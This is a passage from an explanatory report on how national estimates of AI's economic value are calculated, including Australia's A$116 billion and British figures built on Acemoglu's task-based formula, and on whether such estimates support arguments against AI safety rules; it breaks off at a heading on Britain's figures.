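# National estimates of AI's economic value and their use in arguments against AI safety rules

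## What the figures measure and how the argument from them runs

A headline figure for artificial intelligence (AI) is a single sum or percentage estimating what AI could add to a national economy. Governments, consultancies and technology companies publish such figures, and people who want a government to pause, narrow or drop safety rules for AI often cite them. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic policy, estimated in its interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology* that AI could add A$116 billion to the country's gross domestic product. In the same report, the Commission asked ministers to pause work on "mandatory guardrails", a 2024 proposal for binding duties on high-risk uses of AI, until agencies had finished looking for gaps in existing law.

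The trade press immediately linked the estimate to the argument against regulation. The Cyber Daily article *Chalmers & Productivity Commission bullish on AI, but others not so sure* (2025) reported that AI could add more than A$116 billion but that regulations could get in the way. Whether the estimate supports that argument depends on what it measures and how much of the A$116 billion would have been lost because of the guardrails.

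### GDP, value added and productivity

Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what an industry produces, minus the goods and services it uses up to produce it. A bakery that sells bread for 100 and buys flour and power for 60 adds 40. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total GVA of all industries, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies on products, as the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, explains. British documents often give GVA where Australian ones give GDP.

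Both count production at its market price and leave out a lot. If an AI system wrongly rejects a sick person's insurance claim, the suffering is not subtracted from GDP. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Both measures also miss some benefits. The Productivity Commission cites research suggesting that properly counting free digital content would have raised measured US growth by 0.11 percentage points a year between 2005 and 2015.

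Most headline figures start from productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Reserve Bank of Australia's explainer *Productivity* gives the example of a toy factory that adds $5 million of value in a week from 125,000 hours of work, or $40 an hour. Total factor productivity (TFP), which Australian documents call multifactor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If the factory's output rises by 7% while its combined inputs rise by 5%, TFP rises by about 1.9%, which is the part of the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain.

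A single estimate can therefore appear as two different percentages. The Productivity Commission considers a TFP gain of at least 2.3% likely over ten years, which it translates into a 4.3% gain in labour productivity. The labour productivity figure is larger because it also includes the effect of the equipment that firms add once equipment yields more. Anyone comparing national figures has to check which measure each one uses. The statistics that might one day confirm the estimate are also incomplete. The Reserve Bank notes that Australia's statistical bureau calculates TFP for only 16 market industries, which leaves out public administration, schools and hospitals.

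### A yearly level, a cumulative sum and a growth rate

A hypothetical economy produces 1,000 billion a year and would not grow without AI. AI raises its annual output by 4% in equal steps over ten years, so it produces an extra 4 billion in the first year, 8 billion in the second, and so on up to 40 billion in the tenth. Someone could fairly report this same gain as 40 billion a year (the level at the end), 220 billion (the total over the ten years) or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year (the growth rate).

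Britain has figures in all of these forms. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* gives a level. It takes an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise UK productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, and converts it into £55 billion to £140 billion of GVA by 2030. *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, from the consultancy BCG, gives a running total, converting growth of 0.3 to 0.8 points a year into £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. BCG's £1 trillion is about seven times the government's £140 billion, even though it assumes slower growth. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* reports a yearly average of up to £47 billion over a decade, which would total up to £470 billion.

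The A$116 billion figure appears to be an annual amount, although the Commission's description of it sounds like a ten-year total. In the media release for *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Commission wrote that AI would likely add more than A$116 billion to economic activity "over the next decade". But the report's appendix values a 0.5% rise in labour productivity at A$13 billion a year, against a GDP of A$2.67 trillion. Calculated the same way, as a share of GDP, a 4.3% rise is worth about A$115 billion a year, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

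A$116 billion is therefore best read as the yearly gain reached at the end of the decade. If the gain grew by the same amount each year, the ten-year total would be about A$640 billion. If A$116 billion were instead the ten-year total, the final year's gain would be only about A$21 billion. The press release's loose wording makes the estimate look smaller than it is.

The same estimate looks modest as a growth rate, at 0.23 percentage points of TFP a year for ten years. *Australia's multifactor productivity fell in 2024–25, PC analysis finds* (Partis, 2026) gives average growth of 0.4% a year over 20 years. The Productivity Commission's *Australia's productivity performance* gives a five-year average of 0.35% and a fall of 0.53% in 2024–25. AI would therefore add a bit more than half of a normal year's growth each year. That would be a large contribution from one technology, though a fall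 like the one in 2024–25 would cancel about two years of it.

### Potential, scenario and forecast

Headline figures also differ in what their authors claim. A potential is what AI would add if some condition were met, usually that nearly everyone who could use AI did so. The British £47 billion is a potential, since it applies "if AI is fully embraced". A potential is hard to refute, because a shortfall can be explained by the condition not being met. A scenario is the result of one stated set of assumptions, normally published alongside others, like BCG's three. A forecast is what the author expects to happen, so it can turn out to be wrong.

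The Australian estimate has shifted between these. The Productivity Commission's earlier submission, *Adopting artificial intelligence*, said it was "difficult to make a robust forward-looking estimate" of AI's gains and instead cited an outside figure of up to $115 billion for generative AI, which produces text and images. By August 2025 the Commission had its own estimate and called gains above 2.3% "likely", which is forecast wording. Yet in a chart in the interim report, AI "could" contribute A$116 billion, and the main text describes the conversion from productivity into dollars as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that holds population, employment and working hours at current levels. The studies the Commission reviewed estimated TFP gains of 0.5% to 13%. Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), published that December, also gave a dollar figure for the bottom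 of this range, A$26 billion.

These distinctions matter when someone blames a regulation for a shortfall in AI's economic value. An estimate of the potential value under full adoption assumes that nothing slows firms down, including cost, missing skills and old software. The Commission suggests that Australia's low rate of business investment may partly explain why its firms take up AI more slowly than firms elsewhere. Anyone who measured the cost of a safety rule as the gap between the potential and the actual value would attribute the effects of all these obstacles to the rule.

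### What safety rules require

In this report, safety rules are legal duties meant to prevent harm from AI, such as testing, risk management, disclosure and human oversight. Some depend on how the AI is used. The Australian guardrails would have required organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings to test their models, draw up a risk plan, tell users about the AI they were dealing with, and then undergo an assessment to certify that they had complied. The EU's AI Act, which has a similar design, sorts AI into four levels of risk, bans some practices and puts obligations on high-risk systems.

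Other duties apply to the companies that build the most capable models, regardless of how the models are later used. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (Senate Bill 53), for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The Productivity Commission classes it as a narrow law focused on transparency and privacy.

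The two are not always easy to separate. The Australian proposal would also have treated every general-purpose model above a certain technical threshold as high-risk by default. The government had not yet specified the threshold, and the Commission worried that the rule could cover ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The economic effect of a duty depends on who bears it. A duty on hospitals or employers that use AI directly affects domestic adoption. A duty on frontier developers applies to a handful of firms, most of them outside Australia, and affects a Sydney accountant only if it changes what those firms sell, when they sell it or at what price.

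### The argument and its four premises

People seldom write the argument from a headline figure out in full. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. AI will add a large sum to the economy.
2. The proposed rule would reduce the development or adoption of AI.
3. The resulting loss would be a sizeable share of that sum.
4. The loss would exceed the harm that the rule would prevent and that existing law would not.

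If all four claims hold, the government should not pass the rule. A headline figure is evidence only for the claim that AI will add a large sum, because it estimates the total value that AI adds. Someone deciding whether to pass a rule needs to know its marginal effect, which is how much the rule would change that total.

An invented example shows how much smaller the loss from a rule can be than the headline estimate of AI's value. In the economy described earlier, AI ends up adding 40 billion a year. If a rule covers uses of AI that account for a tenth of this gain, and cuts the gain from those uses by a fifth, the loss is a fiftieth of the total, or 0.8 billion a year. Applied to the Australian figure of A$116 billion, the same fractions would give a loss of about A$2.3 billion a year, which is substantial but far below the headline. A rule that delayed every use of AI by a full year would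 cost more: output in the tenth year would be 36 billion higher instead of 40 billion, and the ten-year total would fall from 220 billion to 180 billion. Doubling the headline figure doubles the loss, but the loss also depends on the fraction of the gain that the rule removes, which has to be estimated separately. If that fraction is close to zero, the loss can be small even when the headline figure is very large.

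The fraction could even have the opposite sign. The Commission accepts that consistent and reliable regulation can build trust in AI, and that trust makes businesses more willing to invest in it and adopt it. A rule that had this effect would raise the total.

The Commission wrote in its interim report that it "has not been able to directly estimate the impacts" of its AI reforms, and it repeated the point in the final report. A chart in both reports lists the A$13 billion a year from better use of data as a direct benefit of reform. It lists the A$116 billion separately as "policy footprint", meaning roughly the amount of economic activity that a policy touches. The media release included the A$116 billion figure but not the chart. A few lines below the figure, Commissioner Stephen King warned, without saying by how much, that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could end up "limiting a potentially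 enormous growth opportunity".

Critics understood the argument in its strong form. *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, sums up the message as riches that Australians can have only if they give up some important protections. It also points out that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI. That is a fair objection to the size of the figure, but it doesn't address the rest of the argument. The guardrails could be a good or bad law whether AI turned out to be worth A$26 billion or A$500 billion a year.

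The Commission supported the claim that rules reduce adoption with other material, namely the record of the EU's privacy law and statements from companies that uncertainty about future regulation was making them hesitate. It conceded in the interim report that it was hard to know how far such worries had lowered investment, and it did not estimate the size of the loss.

The Commission's main argument against the guardrails was that few of AI's risks are wholly new and that existing laws, amended where necessary, can deal with most of them. Its best example is medical devices, where the national regulator found close parallels to all ten guardrails in rules that already applied. If the same is true in other sectors, the guardrails would prevent little additional harm, and even a small loss would be enough reason to reject them. This reasoning does not depend on the A$116 billion figure.

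Others dispute that the pattern is general. The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, argued in a submission on the interim report that the Commission's approach can work well for traditional technologies, including some forms of AI. The institute said the approach fails to account for what makes advanced AI exceptional, such as its general-purpose nature and the uncertainty about how its capabilities will develop.

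A headline figure cannot settle that disagreement, because it does not measure harm. It may not even support the side that cites it. AI adds a great deal to an economy only if people use it widely, and wide use in lending, hiring and medicine also creates more chances for damage. If the figure is large, the economy could lose more from a bad rule, but there may also be more potential for harm without any rule.

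## Models that multiply exposed tasks, adoption and savings

Economists who estimate what AI could add to productivity mostly use one short multiplication. The version that others build on comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and it lies behind some official figures too. The UK government's £55 billion to £140 billion, for instance, starts from an OECD study that adapts Acemoglu's method. The formula has four inputs:

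TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × adoption rate × task saving × labour share

Acemoglu estimates that AI could technically speed up work that accounts for 20% of GDP. For 23% of this work by value, or 4.6% of GDP, using AI costs less than it saves, and Acemoglu assumes that firms then adopt it. AI lowers the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost, with the rest going to buildings, machines and other capital, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying this saving by the 4.6% share of GDP gives a productivity gain of 0.66% for the whole economy after ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

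The step from cheaper tasks to a more productive economy relies on Hulten's theorem, which dates from 1978. If a task accounts for 2% of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.2% more productive. For many tasks, one adds up the contributions:

TFP gain ≈ Σ (share of spending × fraction of the work done with AI × fall in cost)

Replacing the separate values with averages gives the four-part product. The theorem lets economists ignore how firms rearrange production afterwards. In an efficient economy, labour and capital are already where they earn the most, so small shifts between uses barely change total output. The calculation also assumes that workers whose time AI frees find equally productive work.

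### How researchers score exposure

The most widely used exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged whether AI could halve the time each task in an occupation takes without lowering the quality. They worked from a list of tasks that models could do at the time, such as summarising a medium-length document, and tasks that models could not do, such as repairing equipment. In a common version of the score, a task that a language model can do directly counts in full, and one that needs extra software counts half. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks.

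Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, built a separate set of scores for the international classification of occupations. They took 29,753 tasks from Polish data and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. After experts reviewed the answers, the researchers trained a model on the corrected ratings to score the remaining tasks.

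To calculate each country's exposure, Murugan and colleagues weighted the ILO scores by the number of people in each occupation. Exposure runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and the share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation between countries. The method assumes that a bookkeeper in Burundi does the same tasks as one in Luxembourg.

Different ways of scoring exposure give very different totals. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) lists 19.9% of GDP from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, 18.5% of tasks in advanced countries from an earlier ILO index, and about 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom from Pizzinelli and colleagues. Pizzinelli and colleagues compared AI with the abilities an occupation requires, while the other two looked at its tasks.

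### Which exposed tasks are worth automating

Acemoglu's 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images) because the costs of building such systems are better documented than for other kinds of AI. They found that, at current costs, a US firm would save more in labour than it spent on the system for 23% of visual tasks.

A task can be exposed to AI and still not be worth automating. A hypothetical warehouse pays $10,000 a year for the time its staff spend checking parcels for damage. A camera system that could do the job costs $15,000 a year, so the manager doesn't buy it. If the price falls by 20% a year, the system will cost $9,600 after two years, and the manager will buy it.

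Svanberg and colleagues modelled such declines. As Aghion and Bunel read their results, a 50% yearly fall in cost would make about 80% of the tasks profitable to automate within ten years, and a 22% fall would make about 50% profitable. The 22% is an estimate of how fast the price of computing has been falling. It is at best a rough guide to the cost of installing AI, because firms also pay for engineers, data and changes to their routines, none of which gets cheaper as fast as computing.

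### Why two estimates differ tenfold

Aghion and Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below shows each input's share of the gap between the two results. Because the inputs are multiplied, the shares are calculated with logarithms so that they add up to 100%.

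| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Adoption rate (exposed tasks that are profitable to automate) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Task saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 100% |

Changing one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time gives a gain of 2.0% with 60% exposure, 1.4% with 50% adoption, or 1.0% with a 40% task saving. The labour share has little effect on the gain, and the difference in labour share may only reflect an older draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper, quotes a gain of 0.71%, the result the formula gives with a labour share of 57%.

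Aghion and Bunel have the better case on adoption. Using a 23% adoption rate for a ten-year estimate means assuming that AI gets no cheaper over that period, which is hard to believe. But their 50% rate still depends on a study of computer vision, and they suspect that generative AI would spread faster.

Exposure is harder to judge because the two figures measure different things. The 60% is a share of work, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are similar. A looser test of exposure probably also includes work that AI helps with only a little, in which case multiplying this larger share by savings from trials on well-suited tasks would overstate the gain. Acemoglu's calculation has the opposite problem, because it applies a 27% saving to tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' raters judged AI could do in half the time. With a 50% saving, Acemoglu's gain would be 1.2%. The 27%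 may still be right, since it comes from trials and the ratings are only judgements about what is possible.

The task savings are averages of a few experiments. Acemoglu uses two, on writing and customer support, while Aghion and Bunel add one on programming that found a much larger effect. Aghion and Bunel also calculate a range by using the lowest and highest value they found in the literature for each input. It runs from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of productivity growth a year. At the top of that range, AI would add about 12% to productivity in ten years.

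Acemoglu instead lowers 0.66% to 0.53%, arguing that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose results are easy to check. Other exposed tasks, such as choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, so an AI system has less to learn from. The cut is about a fifth, the same as if a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on it as on the rest. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, which supports Acemoglu's premise about the experiments. The saving on hard tasks is therefore mostly unmeasured, and it could also be larger than Acemoglu assumed.

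### The OECD's version, industry by industry

Acemoglu's calculation treats the economy as a single unit. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to separate industries, combining measured gains on tasks, each activity's exposure to AI and likely future adoption rates. Its framework comes from an earlier study of the United States, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief), which also models what industries buy from one another. For example, if AI makes accounting cheaper, builders who hire accountants benefit too.

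The UK government's figure of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year comes from the G7 study. It is the estimated gain in labour productivity growth over ten years in countries with high exposure and wide adoption, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The range covers three scenarios, in which firms adopt AI slowly, at a medium pace or fast (policy brief by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). In several other G7 countries the gains are up to 50% smaller, partly because finance and information technology make up less of the economy and partly because the authors assume slower adoption there.

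These numbers measure labour productivity, while the much lower 0.25 to 0.6 points in *Miracle or Myth?* measure TFP, which leaves out the effect of extra equipment. In a standard growth model, once investment has caught up, the rise in labour productivity equals the TFP gain divided by the labour share. With a labour share of 60%, 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP become 0.4 to 1.0 points of labour productivity, which is close to the G7 range. Converting Acemoglu's 0.07 in the same way gives only about 0.1, so most of the gap to the OECD's 1.3 remains.

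### Scenarios to 2030

The newest model has by far the widest range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same core formula inside a larger model that includes investment, wages and unemployment. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published it as a working paper in September of that year. The model's adoption rate is the fraction of the time that workers or firms use AI when they do an affected task. If AI can help review contracts and firms use it for four contracts in ten, the rate is 40%.

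The authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, based on how people use Claude at work, and that the adoption rate on those tasks is 10%. Multiplying these gives the share of all work that involves AI, 1.4%. The three scenarios diverge from that starting point.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
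| Adoption rate on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, with AI doing or assisting 4% of the economy's work, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30% of the work, the same share as in Aghion and Bunel's calculation. The extreme scenario gives a higher figure than theirs because AI saves about twice as much wherever it is used and reaches that share by 2030 instead of 2034.

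Korinek and colleagues stress that these scenarios are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result for 2030 was a GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. This result reflects what the public expects, which is weak evidence about what will happen.

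In the table's substantial scenario, the gain is 3.1% when measured as TFP and 8.3% when measured as GDP. Most of the difference comes from the economy having 13.8% more computers and other capital than it would without AI. That equipment wears out, and GDP does not subtract the cost of replacing it. With the model's own values for the size and lifetime of capital, replacement would use up about 2.4 of the 8.3 percentage points.

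A large total gain can come with large losses for many people. In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third higher, but total pay in office and professional jobs is 31% lower than it would have been without AI, and 17.9% of workers from those jobs are unemployed.

### Estimates from history and from labour costs

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise labour productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were switching to electricity. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007 with the spread of computers and the internet. These increases of 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points a year would add roughly 13% and 8% to labour productivity over a decade.

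This range is for labour productivity, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.8% from their formula, which is for TFP. The conversion used for the OECD figures turns a 6.8% TFP gain into a labour productivity gain of about 11%, so their two methods agree quite well.

That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the historical estimate simply assumes that AI will resemble electricity and computers, and two successful technologies are a small and favourable sample. The timing is also a guess. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning replaced hand-written rules, so they expect the gains now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s. In both historical cases, growth later fell below its starting rate, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States.

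Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, produced one of the best-known early figures in 2023. They estimated how much work generative AI could take over, counted the labour costs that firms would save, and added what displaced workers would produce in new jobs. Korinek and colleagues put the result at roughly 1.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year over ten years. That period begins only once businesses have widely adopted AI, so the estimate has no fixed dates.

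Goldman Sachs treats re-employment as an explicit step, while the short formula leaves it implicit. Korinek and colleagues tested how much re-employment matters. In their extreme scenario, GDP is 36.6% higher than without AI if the wages of office and professional workers adjust immediately, so that few of them lose their jobs. If their wages hardly move and many more become unemployed, the gain is 29.2%. This difference of 7.4 percentage points is much smaller than the effect of the inputs for exposure and adoption.

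### Objections to the formula

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure scores measure whether AI could do a task and ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether anyone uses it. Defenders can reply that the adoption rate is there for exactly this reason. But the 23% and the 50% are estimates of what would be profitable, and firms often leave profitable things undone for years.

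Exposure predicts where people use AI. Murugan and colleagues found that a country scoring 0.10 higher on exposure tends to have twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person, and a rate of generative AI use 19 points higher in Microsoft's data. Rich countries have more office jobs and more money to spend on software, so exposure can't explain all of the difference. The score is also weak evidence of how much of a bookkeeper's exposed work AI is doing.

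A related concern is that the formula applies the same average gain to everyone. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, argues that large estimates implicitly assume late and less exposed adopters gain as much as early, highly exposed ones. If returns fall as adoption spreads, those estimates are too high. Agyekum has so far tested the method only on artificial data, so whether returns diminish in practice remains unknown. The order of tasks can also matter. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time but the client still takes two weeks to approve it, the deal closes hardly any sooner.

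Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, so it only approximates the effect of a technology that reaches a third of all work. Korinek and colleagues solved their model both with the theorem's simple formula and exactly. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%. In the extreme scenario, the corresponding gains are 14.4% and 13.4%, according to the MIT Stone Center's comparison.

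The simple formula gives too high a result if, as the authors assume, tasks depend on each other. When AI makes one task very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, and the tasks AI can't do limit the total gain. If tasks could easily replace one another, the formula's result would be too low, and the authors note that published estimates support both cases. An error of around 10% is small compared with the tenfold gap that comes from the inputs.

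The most serious objection to the formula is that it counts only savings on work people already do, so it misses new products and faster science. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. This criticism of the claim's scope is reasonable. Aghion and Bunel say that their own estimate covers only the production of goods and services. They mention AlphaFold, an AI system for studying proteins, as an example of what is missing, but give no number because they think the size and timing of such effects are too uncertain.

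The omission matters because an invention that improves the process of inventing can keep productivity growth higher for much longer than a one-off gain can. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare a one-off gain to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one.

Korinek and colleagues included research in their model and found little effect by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. This is largely because, in the model, AI helps research by making the economy richer, which increases the research budget. A GDP that is 5% higher therefore raises yearly TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. The model omits some of the ways in which AI research could speed up AI itself, and the researchers call their result a likely lower bound. Leaving out science may have little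 effect on estimates for the next few years, but over decades its contribution could outweigh everything in the formula.

### Where rules and harm would come in

None of the four inputs in the basic formula represents regulation or harm, in either Acemoglu's version or Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu does consider harmful uses of AI, but in a separate calculation. The OECD estimate combines task-level gains, exposure and adoption. Korinek and colleagues print all 44 equations of their model with a list of every parameter, and none represents a rule or a harm. They name catastrophic risks among the things they leave out.

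A harmful use of AI can raise the estimate as much as a helpful one. If AI halves the cost of writing fake product reviews, the estimate rises, just as it does when AI halves the time a hospital spends on discharge letters.

A rule could still change the result through the existing inputs. A ban would remove tasks from the exposed share, costly paperwork would lower adoption, and a duty to have a person check AI's output would reduce the task saving. Suppose such checks used up a quarter of the time saved in Aghion and Bunel's calculation, lowering the saving from 40% to 30%. The ten-year gain would fall from 6.8% to 5.1% if the duty applied to all uses of AI, or to 6.7% if it applied only to high-risk uses that make up a tenth of the total.

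The inputs to these models already reflect existing law, but nobody can tell how much. Firms in the experiments had to obey their country's laws, and any forecast of adoption includes a guess about what lawmakers will do. An adoption rate of 50% could describe a country with strict rules that people trust, or one with hardly any rules. Outside their formula, Aghion and Bunel call for more intervention in competition policy. They argue that weak competition policy let a few technology firms dominate the internet economy and eventually slowed growth, and that governments need to adapt it for AI to deliver the gains they estimate.

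## How Australia and the United Kingdom calculated their official figures

Australia's and Britain's official figures derive from Acemoglu's four-part multiplication. Economists at Australia's Productivity Commission repeated it with two inputs changed. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took growth rates that the OECD had calculated for the UK and converted them into pounds for 2030. Both bodies published their equations, so anyone can repeat the calculations and see which assumptions the totals depend on.

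### Australia's A$116 billion

The Productivity Commission explains its estimate in an appendix to the final report of December 2025. The steps are:

1. AI could technically speed up 20% of the economy's tasks.
2. Using it pays off for 70% of those tasks, so firms use AI for 14% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, output per unit of labour and capital combined rises by 16.4%.
4. Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a TFP gain of 2.3% for the whole economy.
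5. Dividing by labour's share of income, 0.53, gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity.

Without rounding along the way, the last percentage is 4.34%. On a GDP of A$2.67 trillion, that comes to A$116 billion a year, or about A$4,400 per person.

The Commission took the 20% from Acemoglu. It also kept his labour saving of 21.5%, which is the 27% found in experiments, lowered to account for hard tasks. But it changed the adoption rate and the treatment of capital.

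### Why 70% adoption instead of 23%

Acemoglu's 23% comes from the study of computer vision and is based on each firm building its own system at 2022 prices. The Commission objects that computing is getting cheaper and that many firms will buy a finished product instead. It adds that computer vision is a poor guide to language models, which can help with many different tasks.

The Commission then assumes that half of AI use will involve systems firms build for themselves and half will involve ready-made products. For the first half, it assumes that 50% of exposed tasks will be profitable to automate, which is Aghion and Bunel's ten-year figure. For the second half, it uses 90%. The study behind the 23% also found that 88% of the tasks would be worth automating if a single system could serve the whole United States, and the Commission rounds this up to allow for falling prices. It then averages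 50% and 90% to get 70%.

The argument about ready-made products is persuasive. By the Commission's numbers, a chatbot subscription costs about A$40 a month and a 1% rise in the average worker's productivity is worth A$150 a month, so a gain of about 0.3% would cover the subscription. But firms also have to pay to train staff, connect the model to their data and check its output.

The equal split between custom and ready-made systems is a guess, and the Commission gives no data for it. The A$116 billion estimate would fall to A$83 billion if all firms built their own systems and rise to A$149 billion if they all bought ready-made ones.

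A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes firms will have adopted every profitable use within ten years. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly earlier technologies spread in the United States. Ten years after each became easy to use, electricity had reached 23% adoption, computers and the internet 40%, and mobile phones 60%. From this the paper projects that 30% to 60% of firms in the leading countries will use AI in their core business by 2034. The Commission's 70% is above even the fastest of these scenarios, though the comparison is rough because the Commission's figure counts tasks rather than firms.

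### Savings on labour and savings on capital

Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only labour. The Commission illustrates this with a factory that stays the same size but now needs only eight workers to produce what used to take ten. Labour is 53% of total costs, so saving 21.5% of labour costs lowers total costs by 11.4%.

In the Commission's other example, eight programmers with eight laptops and 80% of an office produce what used to take ten programmers, ten laptops and the whole office. Here the firm saves on everything, and the full 21.5% counts as a productivity gain. The Commission assumes that half of all AI use resembles the factory and half resembles the office:

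½ × 0.53 × 21.5% + ½ × 21.5% = 16.4%

The OECD economists Filippucci and colleagues go further than the Commission and treat the whole time saving as a gain in TFP, because the workers in the experiments were also using computers and office space. Timing people at a task doesn't show whether their employer later rents a smaller office, so the experiments don't establish which approach is right. With so little evidence, the Commission's middle position is reasonable. It accounts for about A$36 billion of the A$116 billion.

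### From a percentage to a yearly sum

The 2.3% TFP gain alone would be worth A$61 billion a year. Dividing by 0.53, to allow for the equipment that firms add, contributes another A$55 billion, but this extra investment takes time and money. Filippucci and colleagues allow for investment by multiplying their TFP-based gains by 1.5, whereas dividing by 0.53 is the same as multiplying by about 1.9. With their multiplier, the Australian figure would be A$92 billion.

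The Commission's equations multiply one year's GDP by a percentage and never add up several years, so the A$116 billion is a yearly figure. However, InnovationAus' *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn* describes AI as adding that amount "over the next decade", as did the Commission's own press release. The figure is based on 2023–24 prices and the size of the economy in that year. If GDP grew by 2% a year for other reasons, the same 4.3% would be worth about A$141 billion after ten years.

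A second estimate of A$116 billion, from the consultancy EY, appeared in August 2026, according to Michael West Media's *Report reveals extent of AI boost to Australian economy* (2026). EY based it on its own modelling, which puts the gain in total factor productivity at 2.0% to 2.4% by 2036 (*The economic upside of AI for Australia*).

### How much each assumption matters

The first row below is the Commission's result. The others come from putting different values into its equations.

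| Change to the calculation | TFP gain | GDP gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | A$116 billion |
| 23% adoption, as in Acemoglu | 0.8% | A$38 billion |
| 47% adoption, as in the UK's medium scenario | 1.5% | A$78 billion |
| AI saves only labour, as in Acemoglu | 1.6% | A$80 billion |
| 23% adoption, and AI saves only labour | 0.5% | A$26 billion |
| AI always saves both labour and capital | 3.0% | A$152 billion |
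| No extra investment by firms | 2.3% | A$61 billion |

Restoring both of Acemoglu's assumptions gives A$26 billion, the same amount the Commission reports for the lowest of the studies it reviewed. The 70% adoption rate accounts for about three quarters of the gap between A$26 billion and A$116 billion, measured with logarithms because the inputs multiply. It is therefore the most important assumption for anyone defending or attacking the Australian figure.

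The Commission calls its estimate conservative and considers a TFP gain of at least 2.3% likely. Its figures for exposure and labour saving are on the low side, but its adoption rate isn't. To support "likely", the Commission points out that most other studies expect larger gains. It first sets aside the two lowest estimates, Acemoglu's and one of 1.1% over five years for the EU, because both use the 23% adoption rate. Most of the remaining studies use the same formula with overlapping inputs, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. None of the seven studies the Commission lists is about Australia.

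The top of the Commission's range of 0.5% to 13% is also wrong. The 13% comes from Aghion and Bunel's comparison with electricity and measures labour productivity, but the Commission lists it as TFP. Converting it with the Commission's own labour share gives about 7%. The mistake doesn't affect the A$116 billion, but it makes 2.3% look lower in the range than it is.

### Britain's £55 billion to £140 billion

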